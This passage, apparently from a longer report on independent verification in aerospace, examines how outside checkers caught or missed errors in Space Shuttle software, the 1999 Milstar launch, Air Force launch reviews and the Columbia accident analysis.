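The National Research Council had already warned against using a falling error count as proof of safety, since a single remaining error can destroy a vehicle. It gave more weight to the potentially catastrophic errors that the checkers had found after everyone else had missed them. This is better evidence than the fall from nine to one because it doesn't depend on comparing two periods, though someone else might still have caught the same errors before they mattered.

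### The error on Endeavour

In May 1992 the crew of the Space Shuttle Endeavour tried to meet and repair an Intelsat communications satellite. The software that calculated the engine firings for the rendezvous failed to reach an answer. It stored the Shuttle's position and velocity at high precision but compared them with limits stored at a lower precision. NASA nearly abandoned the rescue before controllers worked around the problem by sending a suitable value from the ground.

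The checkers had been looking for this kind of error. After an earlier problem with numerical precision, the board that controlled the software asked the developers and Intermetrics to look for others. Intermetrics built a tool for the search and found more than 3,400 places in the main software where a calculation mixed two levels of precision. But to save money, the Shuttle program limited the detailed analysis to safety-critical functions, which did not include the rendezvous calculation. Intermetrics also lacked the time and money to search the backup software.

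The National Research Council thought the checkers might well have found the error if the Shuttle program had let them continue, and it blamed their lack of managerial and financial independence from the program. But an independent office with the same budget might have made the same choice, because nobody expected the rendezvous software to endanger the crew, and a checker with limited money would also have started with software that could endanger the crew.

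IBM's programmers had followed the requirements, which specified the precision of each variable. A senior member of IBM's staff told *Aviation Week* that the software had been coded properly and had therefore passed every test before the flight. But one of the requirements was wrong, and more tests against it would not have helped.

### Projects with and without checkers

A controlled trial can avoid some of the problems with the Shuttle record. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), by James Arthur and colleagues, describes a small one funded by NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia. Two groups built software from the same requirements, but only one had independent checkers. The researchers recorded when each group found its faults and how long it took to remove them, then tested how well each finished product worked.

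In *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, Arthur and Nance (2000) report that the group with checkers did better on all three measures. It found errors a full phase earlier (for example, during design instead of coding), needed half as much effort to remove them, and produced substantially more robust software. The checkers helped by finding ambiguous statements in the requirements and design documents before they led to further mistakes.

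Arthur's team reported that the differences were statistically significant. But the test used many faults from only one group on each side, so it can't rule out that the group with checkers was simply better at building software. To show that the checkers made the difference, researchers would need many pairs of teams, which is expensive even for small programs and hardly possible for something like the Shuttle.

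*A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, reached the opposite conclusion. The laboratory, which studied how the agency's programmers worked, used independent checkers on two medium-sized projects in flight dynamics, the calculation of a spacecraft's motion. It compared them with two similar past projects for productivity, reliability and ease of maintenance. The checks improved neither the development process nor the finished software. This comparison was no stronger than the Langley trial, since it involved only four projects and the teams did not work at the same time. But it shows that a check can add cost without visible benefit, at least on software of moderate size.

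The two results may differ because checkers help most when the requirements are unclear or a program has many interacting parts. The Shuttle record fits this explanation, since several of the checkers' most important findings involved the interaction between two companies' software. The published summaries don't describe the projects well enough to test the explanation.

### What the checks cost and saved

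In the late 1990s, independent checks of the Shuttle's software cost $3 million to $3.5 million a year, about 3 percent of what NASA spent on developing and assuring the software. At $3 million a year, the 11 years of checks would have cost about $33 million. That is roughly $400,000 for each of the 80 proposed changes, or $2.5 million for each of the 13 issues that could have endangered a mission. The true cost was probably higher, because more people did the checks in the early years.

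Independent checks may cost proportionally more on other projects. Arthur and Nance cite an estimate by Robert Lewis, who wrote a book on independent verification, that checks from the requirements stage through deployment add 10 to 18 percent to development costs. The percentage is lower for larger projects. The Shuttle's percentage may also have been low because its checkers covered only the most critical functions and relied on the developer's tests.

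Savings on repairs can offset these costs. A 1981 study by Jane Radatz, which Arthur and Nance also cite, estimated that projects recovered 20 to 28 percent of the cost of the checks if checking began when programmers started writing code, and 92 to 180 percent if it began with the requirements. Arthur and Nance strongly favour independent checks, and they selected this evidence to answer complaints about cost.

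Zelkowitz and Rus could not calculate the savings for the Shuttle, so they cited earlier work on similar NASA software that put the return on investment between 1.3 and 1.8. If this means that each dollar spent on checks saved $1.30 to $1.80, spending $3 million on them would save $3.9 million to $5.4 million.

Analysts producing a figure like this have to estimate when the developer would otherwise have found each defect and how much the later repair would have cost. The saving is small if the developer would have found most of the defects a week later, but keeping a single defect from reaching space might save the cost of a whole mission. Savings on ordinary repairs are also a poor measure of the value of preventing rare disasters, which was NASA's main reason for checking the Shuttle. A program could therefore be right to pay for checks even if it lost money on them for 20 years.

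### Estimating what two checkers both missed

None of these counts shows how many defects remain. A checker who finds few may have examined excellent software or may have done a poor job. One way to tell is to have two checkers examine the same software separately and count the defects that both find. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, and count the marked fish in a second catch.

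Suppose the first checker finds n1 defects, the second finds n2, and m defects appear on both lists. The second checker has found a fraction m / n1 of the defects on the first list. If that list is a fair sample of all the defects, the second checker has found about the same fraction of the total, N. Therefore n2 / N = m / n1, which rearranges to:

N = n1 × n2 / m

If the first checker finds 40 defects and the second finds 30, with 12 in common, the second found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30 percent. The second checker's 30 defects should therefore be about 30 percent of the total, so the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the checkers found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different defects, which leaves an estimated 42 that neither found.

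If the checkers have 20 defects in common instead of 12, the estimated total falls to 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. They have found 50 different defects, so only 10 seem to remain. The software looks much safer than in the first case, even though the checkers have found fewer different defects.

That conclusion is justified only if the checkers find defects independently, meaning that a defect found by one is no more likely to be found by the other. Suppose the software has 100 defects, and 40 of them come from a mistaken requirement that both checkers accept. Neither checker will find those 40. If one checker finds 40 of the other 60 defects and the second finds 30, we would expect 20 to appear on both lists. Together they would have found 50 defects, and the formula would give a total of 60, implying that 10 remain when there are actually 50 left.

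Even a partial blind spot shared by both checkers can make the estimate too low. If some defects are easier to find than others, both checkers will tend to find the easy ones and miss the hard ones. The estimate can also be too high. If one checker concentrates on the launch software and the other on landing, they will have few defects in common, and the formula will give a large number of undiscovered defects that may not exist. Small changes in the number of shared defects also affect the estimate. With 10 defects in common instead of 12, the first example would give a total of 120 instead of 100.

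We can't use this method on the Shuttle record because Zelkowitz and Rus don't report how many defects the developer and the checkers both found. The method also requires the two searches to be independent, but the checkers spent much of their time studying the developer's tests. To get a usable estimate, a program would have to keep the two groups apart until both had submitted their lists of defects. It would then lose some of the benefit of close cooperation, which the National Academies considered the most valuable part of independent verification.

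### Programmers who make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure how often people who work separately make the same mistakes. By 1986, some engineers had proposed running several versions of a program at once and accepting the majority's answer, assuming that different versions would rarely fail together. Aircraft and railways were already using pairs of separately developed programs. That year, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 programs that students had written from one specification.

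Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They could use any reference books but could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million cases and compared the answers with those of a carefully tested reference program.

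The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer in 99 percent of cases. But different programs tended to fail on the same cases. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led two or more to fail on the same case about 126 times in a million. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

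The researchers found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved mistakes that two or more students had made. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are mathematically equivalent but can give different answers when a computer rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Programs with these mistakes had passed the 200 acceptance tests.

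In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities. Even the student with the most experience of similar software made several of the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of the problem were harder than others, so different people tended to make mistakes in the same places. They didn't think the specification caused the shared mistakes, because other researchers had already used an earlier version and its ambiguities had been corrected.

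Most of the students in the experiment had less than a year of work experience, and the longest program had only 1,004 lines, compared with about 500,000 in the Shuttle's main software. Knight and Leveson said their result might not extend to other programs. Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA, had helped develop the multi-version method. He and his former students argued that more disciplined development and testing would have removed most of the shared faults.

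In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also pointed to a later project led by NASA's Langley center, in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using methods closer to those the critics recommended. Its researchers, who included one of the critics, also found that the programs did not fail independently.

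These experiments tested people who write software, not people who check it. Checkers look for faults in someone else's work, which may help them notice assumptions that a programmer would make without thinking. But Leveson and another colleague, Timothy Shimeall, found in a study of eight programs that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that made several programs fail together. Knight and Leveson suggested that this may be because the people who design the tests overlook the same cases as the programmers.

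AI models that write software also make shared mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. They found 429 cases of simultaneous failure, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Even so, taking the majority answer of three programs reduced average failures per million cases from 387 to 131.

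A second check can therefore be useful even when its mistakes overlap with those of the first, but it provides less protection than it would if the mistakes were independent. Hiring another company is not enough to prevent this overlap if its engineers have similar training, read the same requirements and study the same test results. Technical independence, as IEEE 1012 defines it, addresses only part of the problem. Knight and Leveson thought software engineers might also need to work out in advance how supposedly separate parts could fail together and change the design to prevent it, as hardware engineers do.

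## Engineering checks before launch: the Air Force failures of 1998 and 1999

The US Air Force has several groups check a rocket before it launches a military satellite, so that one group can catch an error another misses. In April 1999 all of them missed a mistyped number, and the Air Force lost a communications satellite. It was the third launch failure in less than nine months for the Titan IV, the Air Force's heavy-lift rocket. The failures followed several years of cuts to the outside checks.

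### What the Aerospace Corporation does before a launch

The Air Force's main outside checker is the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit company founded in 1960 to advise the government on space programs. It makes no rockets and does not compete with the companies that do. Johnson (2003), its vice president in charge of launch operations, described its work to Congress in *Statement of Mr. Ray F. Johnson*. The corporation had about 2,400 scientists and engineers, who could see the contractors' proprietary data. It was independent of those contractors but not of the Air Force, its main sponsor.

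The work starts at the requirements stage and continues after the rocket flies. Aerospace's specialists build their own mathematical models and use them to test the contractor's results. Resident engineers follow the hardware from the factory to the launch pad. After the flight, the corporation analyses telemetry (the data a rocket radios back), which it collects and processes separately from the contractor. The flight data can reveal errors in the models before the next launch.

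Engineers also study the history of individual parts. According to a 2007 article in Crosslink, the corporation's magazine, reviewers look for parts that the contractor decided to use even though they didn't meet their specification, unexplained failures, and work done out of sequence. They also look for test results that differ from earlier ones, because these often mean that something has changed in production.

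Aerospace then writes to the Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center in California with its own verdict on whether the rocket is ready. The center's commander makes the final decision. According to Johnson, the process requires positive evidence that a rocket is fit to fly, so doubters don't have to prove that a problem will cause a failure. The NASA software checkers Easterbrook described were in a weaker position because they had to convince executives that a risk justified a repair.

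### What acquisition reform removed

In the 1990s the Defense Department tried to buy weapons and spacecraft more cheaply by giving contractors more freedom, a policy called acquisition reform. Air Force rules in the 1980s had required an additional review of every rocket by a team of government, contractor and Aerospace staff. These teams were large and were disbanded after each mission, and they often reported so late that any repair was expensive. The Space and Missile Systems Center largely eliminated the reviews in the mid-1990s to save money, according to Crosslink. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, kept its own reviews.

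The government also gave contractors responsibility for the performance of whole systems. A joint panel of the Defense Science Board and the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board concluded in *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003) that this policy had marginalised the government's program managers and replaced oversight with insight. The panel also thought the reforms had left the government with too few capable systems engineers to supervise contractors' engineering.

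Between 1994 and 1999, the Air Force cut Aerospace's support for monitoring the software of the Centaur, an upper stage that carried some Titan payloads to their final orbits, by more than 50 percent. Leveson's paper *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* takes this figure from the Air Force's accident investigation. The Titan program office had no full-time staff working on the software. Its managers considered the software "mature, stable" and free of past problems, so they used their limited resources on hardware.

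The Air Force also greatly reduced the number of engineers at the launch site without planning which tasks the remaining engineers should do. In *Launch failures*, a critical history of launch management, Eleazer blames Air Force Space Command, which took over the launch sites in 1990 and wanted to run them with fewer engineers.

Officials expected to make further cuts. In June 1999, about six weeks after the last Titan failure, Keith R. Hall, the Air Force's assistant secretary for space, told Congress about plans for two new rocket families, the Atlas V and Delta IV (Hall, 1999, *Statement of Mr. Keith R. Hall*). He said that buying launches as a fixed-price service would let the Air Force "radically downsize" its program office, and that the new program would save $6.2 billion.

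### Five failures in nine months

The Air Force counted five failures between August 1998 and May 1999:

| Date | Rocket | Payload | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 12, 1998 | Titan IVA | Spy satellite | Damaged wiring short-circuited, and the rocket exploded about 41 seconds after launch |
| August 26, 1998 | Delta III | Commercial satellite | The control system used up its hydraulic fluid trying to correct a roll, and the rocket broke apart |
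| April 9, 1999 | Titan IVB | Missile-warning satellite | A wrapped connector kept two parts of the upper stage from separating properly |
| April 30, 1999 | Titan IVB | Milstar communications satellite | A wrong constant in the Centaur's software made the upper stage tumble |
| May 1999 | Delta III | Orion, a commercial satellite | The rocket's second flight also failed and left the satellite stranded |

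The three Titan failures cost nearly $3 billion, according to an Air Force statement in Spaceflight Now's *Titan 4 failures blamed on engineering, workmanship* (1999). Boeing gave the journalist Furniss its explanation for the first loss of the Delta III, a new commercial rocket, and Aviation Week (1999) reported the second.

In the first Titan loss, investigators found damaged insulation in a wiring harness, according to Space Daily's *Titan Accident Report Released* (1999). Eleazer writes that the rocket had a long record of electrical problems, which managers overlooked to stay on schedule. A review of hardware history is meant to catch such patterns.

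The second Titan loss is harder to blame on the cuts. Mantz, in *DSP-19 Accident Investigation Board Executive Summary*, reported that the assembly instructions for the connector's thermal wrap matched the engineering drawing. But design documents from 1978 had left out special requirements for the separation. An inspector could have checked the work against the drawing and found nothing wrong. Eleazer adds that photographs and flight data from earlier missions showed milder forms of the same problem. The omission went uncorrected for two decades, including the years when the Air Force still required independent reviews.

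### A wrong number in the Centaur's software

Leveson traces the Milstar error through every check that might have caught it. Lockheed Martin was the prime contractor. The Centaur's navigation unit contained Honeywell software that measured the vehicle's motion and Lockheed software that used those measurements to steer. Honeywell's software included a filter to stop the Centaur from reacting to fuel sloshing inside the satellite. The satellite's manufacturer had already told Lockheed that the filter was unnecessary, but Lockheed kept it to keep all the Milstar flights consistent.

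In December 1997, Lockheed's control engineers sent the company's software group a memo with the correct filter constants and the location of an electronic copy. In February 1999, when a software engineer assembled the data for the flight, the electronic file was no longer there. He had to combine more than 700 constants from files and paper memos. He chose another file as a starting point and typed five filter constants into it by hand.

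One of the filter's constants should have been −1.992476, or −0.1992476 × 10¹ in exponent form. The engineer entered the exponent as 0 instead of 1, which made the constant a tenth of its correct value. With this constant, the filter reduced the measured roll rate to almost zero, so the steering software could not detect that the Centaur was rolling.

The engineer's supervisor did not check the typed values. A control engineer compared a printout with the original memo, but the two documents used different number formats and he overlooked the exponent. He did not know that anyone had typed the constants by hand. Lockheed's quality assurance staff checked only that the approval form had the right signatures. They had rated the constants as low risk because they had caused no trouble on earlier flights.

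Lockheed also tested the complete navigation system in its own laboratory, but with a simulation file built from the correct constants. Loading the flight values instead would have revealed the error. The laboratory was equipped to do this, but after a series of corporate mergers, its engineers no longer knew it was possible.

### Why the independent check missed it

Analex, a separate company, was responsible for independent verification of the flight software and divided the work between two offices. Its Cleveland office checked the design of the autopilot, using a report that contained the correct constant. Its Denver office checked whether the software carried out that design, but ran its simulations with default constants because the engineers there believed the simulation would not exercise the filter enough to test the real constants. After the accident, they found that simulating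 with the real constants would have exposed the error.

The Denver office also checked that the constants had not changed when they were converted from one format to another. The wrong number passed because it was the same before and after. Analex and Lockheed had agreed that Analex's "truth baseline" would be the list of constants that Lockheed had signed off. The Denver engineers did not know that someone had typed the filter constants by hand, or that these might differ from the ones Cleveland had reviewed.

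Leveson concludes that each part of the independent check worked as planned, but that the plan could not have detected this error. Lockheed and the government had both approved the plan. Comparing the constants loaded for the flight with Cleveland's design report would have shown the mistake, but the plan did not assign anyone to do this. Analex was outside Lockheed, but it accepted Lockheed's list as correct. Under IEEE's standard, checkers are to test any tool they share with the developer for faults, and a similar rule for shared data would have helped here.

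Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* describes the Milstar loss as one of five accidents in which engineers failed to test the software as it would fly. Ariane 5's engineers ran simulations with the flight path of Ariane 4. In both cases, engineers had decided that a more realistic test was impossible or unhelpful, and investigators later found that such a test could have revealed the error.

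Lockheed's laboratory, Analex's Denver office and a test at the launch site all used substitute constants, so none of them could detect the error, and more tests of the same kind would not have found it either.

### Warnings at the launch site

A week before the launch, Lockheed staff at Cape Canaveral noticed that the roll rates were much lower than expected. A guidance engineer left a voicemail for the control engineers in Denver and emailed her supervisor. The supervisor and the lead control engineer discussed the low rates and attributed them to the new constants, which technicians had loaded on April 14. They were right, but neither checked whether the constants were correct. Nobody in Denver spoke to the guidance engineer or asked to see a printout of her data.

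On launch day another engineer saw the low rates and tested the gyros. The test program used default constants and reported that the gyros were working. A third engineer noticed the readings too, but had no procedure for reviewing them and nothing to compare them with. Even a rocket standing on the pad should detect the Earth's rotation, but this one kept reporting a roll rate of zero. The Air Force had not assigned anyone to monitor the roll rate.

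The Centaur began to roll back and forth during its first engine burn. It used almost 85 percent of its control propellant to steady itself, then tumbled during the second and third burns. It released Milstar in an orbit between 549 and 3,347 miles high instead of the planned 22,300 miles. The satellite had cost about $800 million and the rocket $433 million.

Aerospace might have caught the error if the Air Force had not cut its software monitoring, but Leveson could not tell from the accident report what part the corporation had played. More monitors might have noticed that nobody was testing the real constants, or they might have trusted the approved plan, as everyone else did.

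### What the Air Force restored

President Clinton asked for a report on the failures, and the Air Force and the National Reconnaissance Office set up the Broad Area Review to examine the whole launch process. Larry Welch, a retired general and former Air Force chief of staff, led the review, which made 19 recommendations in November 1999. Johnson summarised its main conclusion as being that disciplined systems engineering was lacking, and that the government had made the problem worse by dismantling its oversight too early. The reviewers also said that properly conducted independent review was essential to success.

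Another weakness was that no single organisation had been responsible for following a rocket from its design to the delivery of a satellite in orbit, according to *Mission Assurance*, which Pawlikowski wrote as deputy director of the National Reconnaissance Office. The Air Force gave this responsibility to the commander of the Space and Missile Systems Center, who had to certify each rocket one or two weeks before launch.

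The contractors held their own reviews. Lockheed's panel found that the company had focused too much on cutting costs and too little on supervising quality, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Review Faults Lockheed on Quality*. Its chairman, Thomas Young, was not a complete outsider, since he was a former president of Martin Marietta, one of the companies that had merged to form Lockheed Martin. Boeing (1999) announced the results of a review, led by former Air Force secretary Sheila Widnall, of its rockets and upper stage.

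In 2001 the Space and Missile Systems Center brought back its independent reviews. A permanent team with an annual budget replaced the earlier groups, which had formed for one mission and then disbanded. Aerospace supplied ten full-time members. The team usually began work on a rocket a year before launch, which left more time for repairs. It reported to the center's commander, separately from the main Aerospace group that wrote the readiness letter.

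The Air Force also changed what it paid contractors to do. Its Titan contract had let Lockheed keep a share of any savings. After the August 1998 failure, the Air Force made that share depend on successful launches. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that the failure also cost Lockheed $29 million of a possible $37 million bonus. These sums were small compared with the cost of a lost satellite. For the Atlas V and Delta IV, the Air Force later added a separate contract that covered the contractors' engineers, facilities and data sharing regardless of how many rockets flew, so it no longer had to buy mission assurance one launch at a time.

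### How much of the later record the checks explain

By 2007 the Air Force and the National Reconnaissance Office had gone about six years with what Crosslink called an "unprecedented string of successful launches". Pawlikowski also credited mission assurance with the improvement, but both accounts came from organisations that ran the checks.

A run of successes after the reforms is limited evidence that they worked, because most launches succeeded before them too. The Air Force put its historical success rate at 94 to 95 percent. If each launch has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of 30 successes in a row is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent, and the chance of 60 in a row is about 5 percent. A long run suggests that launches became more reliable, but a few dozen successes could be luck. Some improvement was also likely after such a bad year, even without any changes.

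The Air Force was replacing its rockets during the same period. The Atlas V and Delta IV used common boosters and standard connections to their payloads, which gave engineers fewer variations to manage. Lockheed replaced the managers of its rocket and satellite businesses and made more than 200 changes to its engineering, design and manufacturing procedures. Any of these changes could have prevented failures without help from outside checkers.

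The reviewers' findings are more direct evidence, as they were for the Shuttle. Crosslink describes a solid rocket motor with a nozzle that had fallen off a pallet before workers installed it. The manufacturer's analysis had approved the nozzle without considering the rapidly changing forces of the fall or of flight. Another motor had a nozzle liner made from two batches of tape, whose mechanical properties differed by as much as a factor of two. The manufacturer had not analysed the effect, and the reviewers concluded that the motor should not fly until it did. On another rocket, reviewers studying assembly photographs spotted a wiring harness that might rub against the structure, a problem that investigators had linked to an earlier failure.

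Nobody knows how many of these rockets would have failed without the checks. In one case, the reviewers could not trace a motor's design back to a version that had passed its qualification tests. The Air Force launched it with a higher risk rating, and it worked. The checks probably prevented some losses, but nobody can tell from the published record how much of the credit belongs to the checks and how much to the new rockets.

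The checks did not remove every fault. In October 2012, an upper-stage engine underperformed on a Delta IV carrying a GPS satellite, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The satellite still reached its proper orbit, but the Air Force ordered a formal accident investigation. A count of successful launches would miss this problem.

### Cutting the checks again

The Space Force, which took over military launches from the Air Force, must now check more launches with limited staff. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Certification of Space Launch Vehicles* (2020) warned that too little time for independent verification could leave officials unable to judge whether a new rocket was reliable. The auditors also wanted a better assessment of rockets with reused parts. By then, the Air Force had certified two versions of SpaceX's Falcon rocket.

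Aerospace organises its checks in a list that it created after the Broad Area Review. The list has about 500 tasks for validating a rocket's design and about 200 that recur with each launch. Conley (2024), in *LVM Confidence Factor*, a presentation by one of the corporation's chief engineers, gives the scale for how deeply its staff examine each task:

| Level | What Aerospace does |
|---|---|
| 5 | Complete modelling and analysis of its own |
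| 4 | Partial modelling and analysis of its own |
| 3 | Limited analysis that relies largely on the contractor's assumptions |
| 2 | Review of the contractor's documents |
| 1 | Monitoring of a very small part of those documents |
| 0 | Nothing, because the task is suspended |

For each recurring task, engineers rate their confidence in the contractor on six subjects, including design margins, test results and flight experience. If confidence is high, they can lower the task's level. By November 2024 they had assessed 177 recurring tasks for the Falcon, lowered the level of 115 and suspended four. Conley says the method maintains confidence in launches without increasing risk, but the presentation contains no failure data to test this.

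The Titan office also cut its checks because of a good record. The current method is more careful, since engineers must write down their reasons and any remaining gaps, and chief engineers at both Aerospace and the Space Force must approve each reduction. But past flights provide little assurance about a number that someone types in for the next flight. The method leaves a technical review board and the same chief engineers to decide how closely to check the features of a particular mission, so catching an error like the one on Milstar would depend on their judgment. A review of documents alone could also miss such an error, because the signed documents in 1999 contained the wrong constant.

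Conley acknowledges that lighter checks could make new, widespread problems harder to detect and cause engineers to lose the skills they need for the hardest ones. The Aerospace Corporation therefore plans to repeat some of the reduced tasks in greater depth at set intervals or when a mission's features call for it. It has also automated some of its launch analysis with software that writes reports and flags results for engineers to inspect. The Space Force planned to fly several missions on Vulcan, United Launch Alliance's newer rocket, with the full set of checks before considering any reductions.

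## Relying on the contractor's safety analysis: the Columbia accident

By 2003, cuts like those the Air Force made in the 1990s had left NASA dependent on contractors for much of its engineering knowledge of the Space Shuttle. On January 16 that year, 81.7 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the front edge of the left wing. During the 16-day flight, NASA relied on a contractor's mathematical model to estimate the damage and concluded that the crew was in no danger. On February 1, hot air entered the wing through a hole in its heat protection and melted the structure inside. Columbia broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, and all seven astronauts died.

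The fullest account of the accident is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The board had 13 members and a staff of more than 120. About 400 NASA engineers supported them, so the inquiry depended partly on the agency it was investigating.

### What NASA handed to United Space Alliance

In the decade before the accident, the Shuttle program's budget lost 40 percent of its purchasing power, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. To save money, NASA signed the Space Flight Operations Contract in 1996. The contract gave most of the work of operating the Shuttle to a single company, United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The company oversaw costs, production and safety, so it had to both save money and judge whether the savings were safe. NASA kept insight into safety through reviews and metrics.

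As work moved from NASA to its contractors, so did technical knowledge. Experienced NASA engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones took over monitoring the contract. NASA came to rely on United Space Alliance and its subcontractors to identify, track and solve problems. It also reduced its safety staff and dropped more than half of the inspections that government inspectors were required to perform. Inspections on the ground could not have shown what the foam did to the wing in flight, but the cuts also removed people with hands-on knowledge of the Shuttle whom NASA needed in January 2003.

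The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Review of Shuttle Program Risks* asked whether NASA and the company would keep enough people with the right skills. In November 1996 the panel concluded that the changes had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another outside team told NASA that its safety organisation was not independent enough and that the program was using past success to justify taking greater risks.

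By 2001, NASA no longer required Boeing, which analysed hazards for United Space Alliance, to consider the Shuttle as a whole. Boeing examined each subsystem separately, although the hazard of foam from the tank hitting the wing involves two of them. An older hazard report covered debris, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered it useless for making decisions.

### What the Crater model could predict

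NASA's photo analysts noticed the strike on launch film the day after liftoff. None of the cameras had a clear view of the impact, partly because one had a badly maintained lens and was out of focus. Engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance formed a Debris Assessment Team, with one leader from NASA and one from United Space Alliance.

Boeing's analysts worked through the holiday weekend. From the film they estimated that the foam measured either 20 × 20 × 2 inches or 20 × 16 × 6 inches, and that it had hit the wing at about 750 feet per second and an angle of less than 20 degrees. The board later found these estimates remarkably accurate. The analysts then used Crater, a Boeing formula for how deeply debris penetrates the Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles:

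p = 0.0195 × d^0.55 × L^0.45 × (v − v₀)^(2/3) × r^0.27 / (R^(1/6) × S^(1/4))

Here p is the depth of the damage, and d, L and r are the diameter, length and density of the debris. v is the part of the debris's speed directed straight into the tile, and v₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. R and S are the tile's density and strength. Engineers derived the original equation in 1966 to study damage from tiny meteoroids. They later adapted it to the tiles and compared it with tests.

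Boeing predicted the tile damage with a formula that had been tested on debris no larger than 3 cubic inches. Boeing's larger estimate of the foam's volume was 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as much, and the board's best estimate was 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as much. Engineers had validated the formula for diameters up to 2 inches, but the analysts entered 6 inches. All else equal, the formula predicts a hole about 11 times as deep for a cylinder 6 inches wide and 20 inches long as for the largest test cylinder, but no test had shown whether real tiles behave this way.

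The tests also struck single tiles instead of groups. In 1992 a piece of foam measuring about 26 by 10 inches came off the same part of the tank, and the Shuttle returned with the largest area of tile damage in the program's history. Tests in 1999 still used small pieces, and nobody tested larger debris because engineers did not believe it could hit the Shuttle.

The angle and location of the strike were uncertain too. Foam traveling at 750 feet per second has a speed perpendicular to the tile of about 257 feet per second if it strikes at 20 degrees, but only 130 if it strikes at 10 degrees. The location mattered because some areas, such as the seals around the landing gear doors, were much more vulnerable than others.

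The Boeing engineer who ran Crater was trained to use it but had done so only twice, and he had reservations about applying it to such a large piece of foam. Nobody asked the more experienced engineers in Huntington Beach, California, who had done or supervised this work on earlier missions, whether Crater suited this case. Boeing had just finished moving the work to Houston. In October 2002, the Shuttle program had predicted that the move would increase the risk to missions because few of the experienced engineers were willing to relocate.

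### How engineers explained the warnings away

Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than the thickness of the tile, which could have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The team discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small debris and did not account for a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The team had no evidence that these points, though reasonable for small debris, applied to a piece hundreds of times larger.

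The front edge of the wing is made of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite, instead of tiles. For these panels the team used a similar formula, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 with cylinders of ice less than an inch wide. It predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees. In one of the paths the team considered, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that foam would not break through even at that angle because it is less dense than ice. Some were uncomfortable with this argument, but the team did not analyze the panels further.

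Both formulas were unsuitable, but both gave a warning. The team used its judgment to draw a reassuring conclusion from the results, so a more accurate model might not have been enough if the engineers had treated its results the same way.

### From 40 minutes to three

On the morning of January 24, Boeing and United Space Alliance staff presented the team's results to Don McCormack, the manager of the mission's engineering support room. So many engineers attended that some stood in the hallway. The presenters stressed the uncertainties but concluded that their analysis did not show a threat to the flight.

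One of the contractor's slides was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Only its last lines showed that the foam was far outside the range of the tests, at 1,920 cubic inches compared with 3. Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information, studied the slide for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board and suggested that a better title would have described the models as irrelevant.

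The briefing took 40 minutes. An hour after it began, McCormack summarized it in about three minutes, without showing the slides, for the Mission Management Team, the senior managers in charge of the flight. He told them that the size of the foam and the location and angle of the impact were uncertain, but that the analysis did not predict a burn-through. He did not say how far outside Crater's tested range the foam was. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, asked whether the damage would only require repairs after landing, and McCormack agreed. Nobody asked a technical question about the analysis, and the official minutes left out the foam strike.

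The part of the analysis covering a possible strike near the landing gear door was still unfinished. The team completed it two days later and again found no danger. Mission Control had told Columbia's commander and pilot by email the night before the briefing that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

### The photographs nobody took

A photograph of the wing would have provided evidence that did not depend on Crater. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for military images:

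| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked |
|---|---|---|
| January 17 | The head of NASA's photo analysis group | A Shuttle program manager at Kennedy Space Center |
| January 21 | A United Space Alliance manager, on behalf of engineers on the debris team | The program's head of systems integration |
| January 21 | Rodney Rocha, the debris team's NASA leader | His own managers in the engineering directorate |

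On January 22 the military began looking for suitable cameras, but NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Ham had asked several managers, but not the debris team, whether they had a "requirement" for images, and all said no. A United Space Alliance manager told one of the team's leaders that NASA would seek images only if the need was mandatory. The engineers therefore had to prove that the damage was dangerous before they could get the images that might show whether it was. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his superiors.

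Managers also doubted that the images would be clear enough, but nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do. According to notes the board obtained, Ham said nothing could be done even if the images showed damage. At the board's request, NASA later studied whether astronauts could have repaired the wing in orbit or the shuttle Atlantis could have rescued the crew. The board concluded that such an attempt might have brought the crew home.

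### Why the safety office could not offer a second opinion

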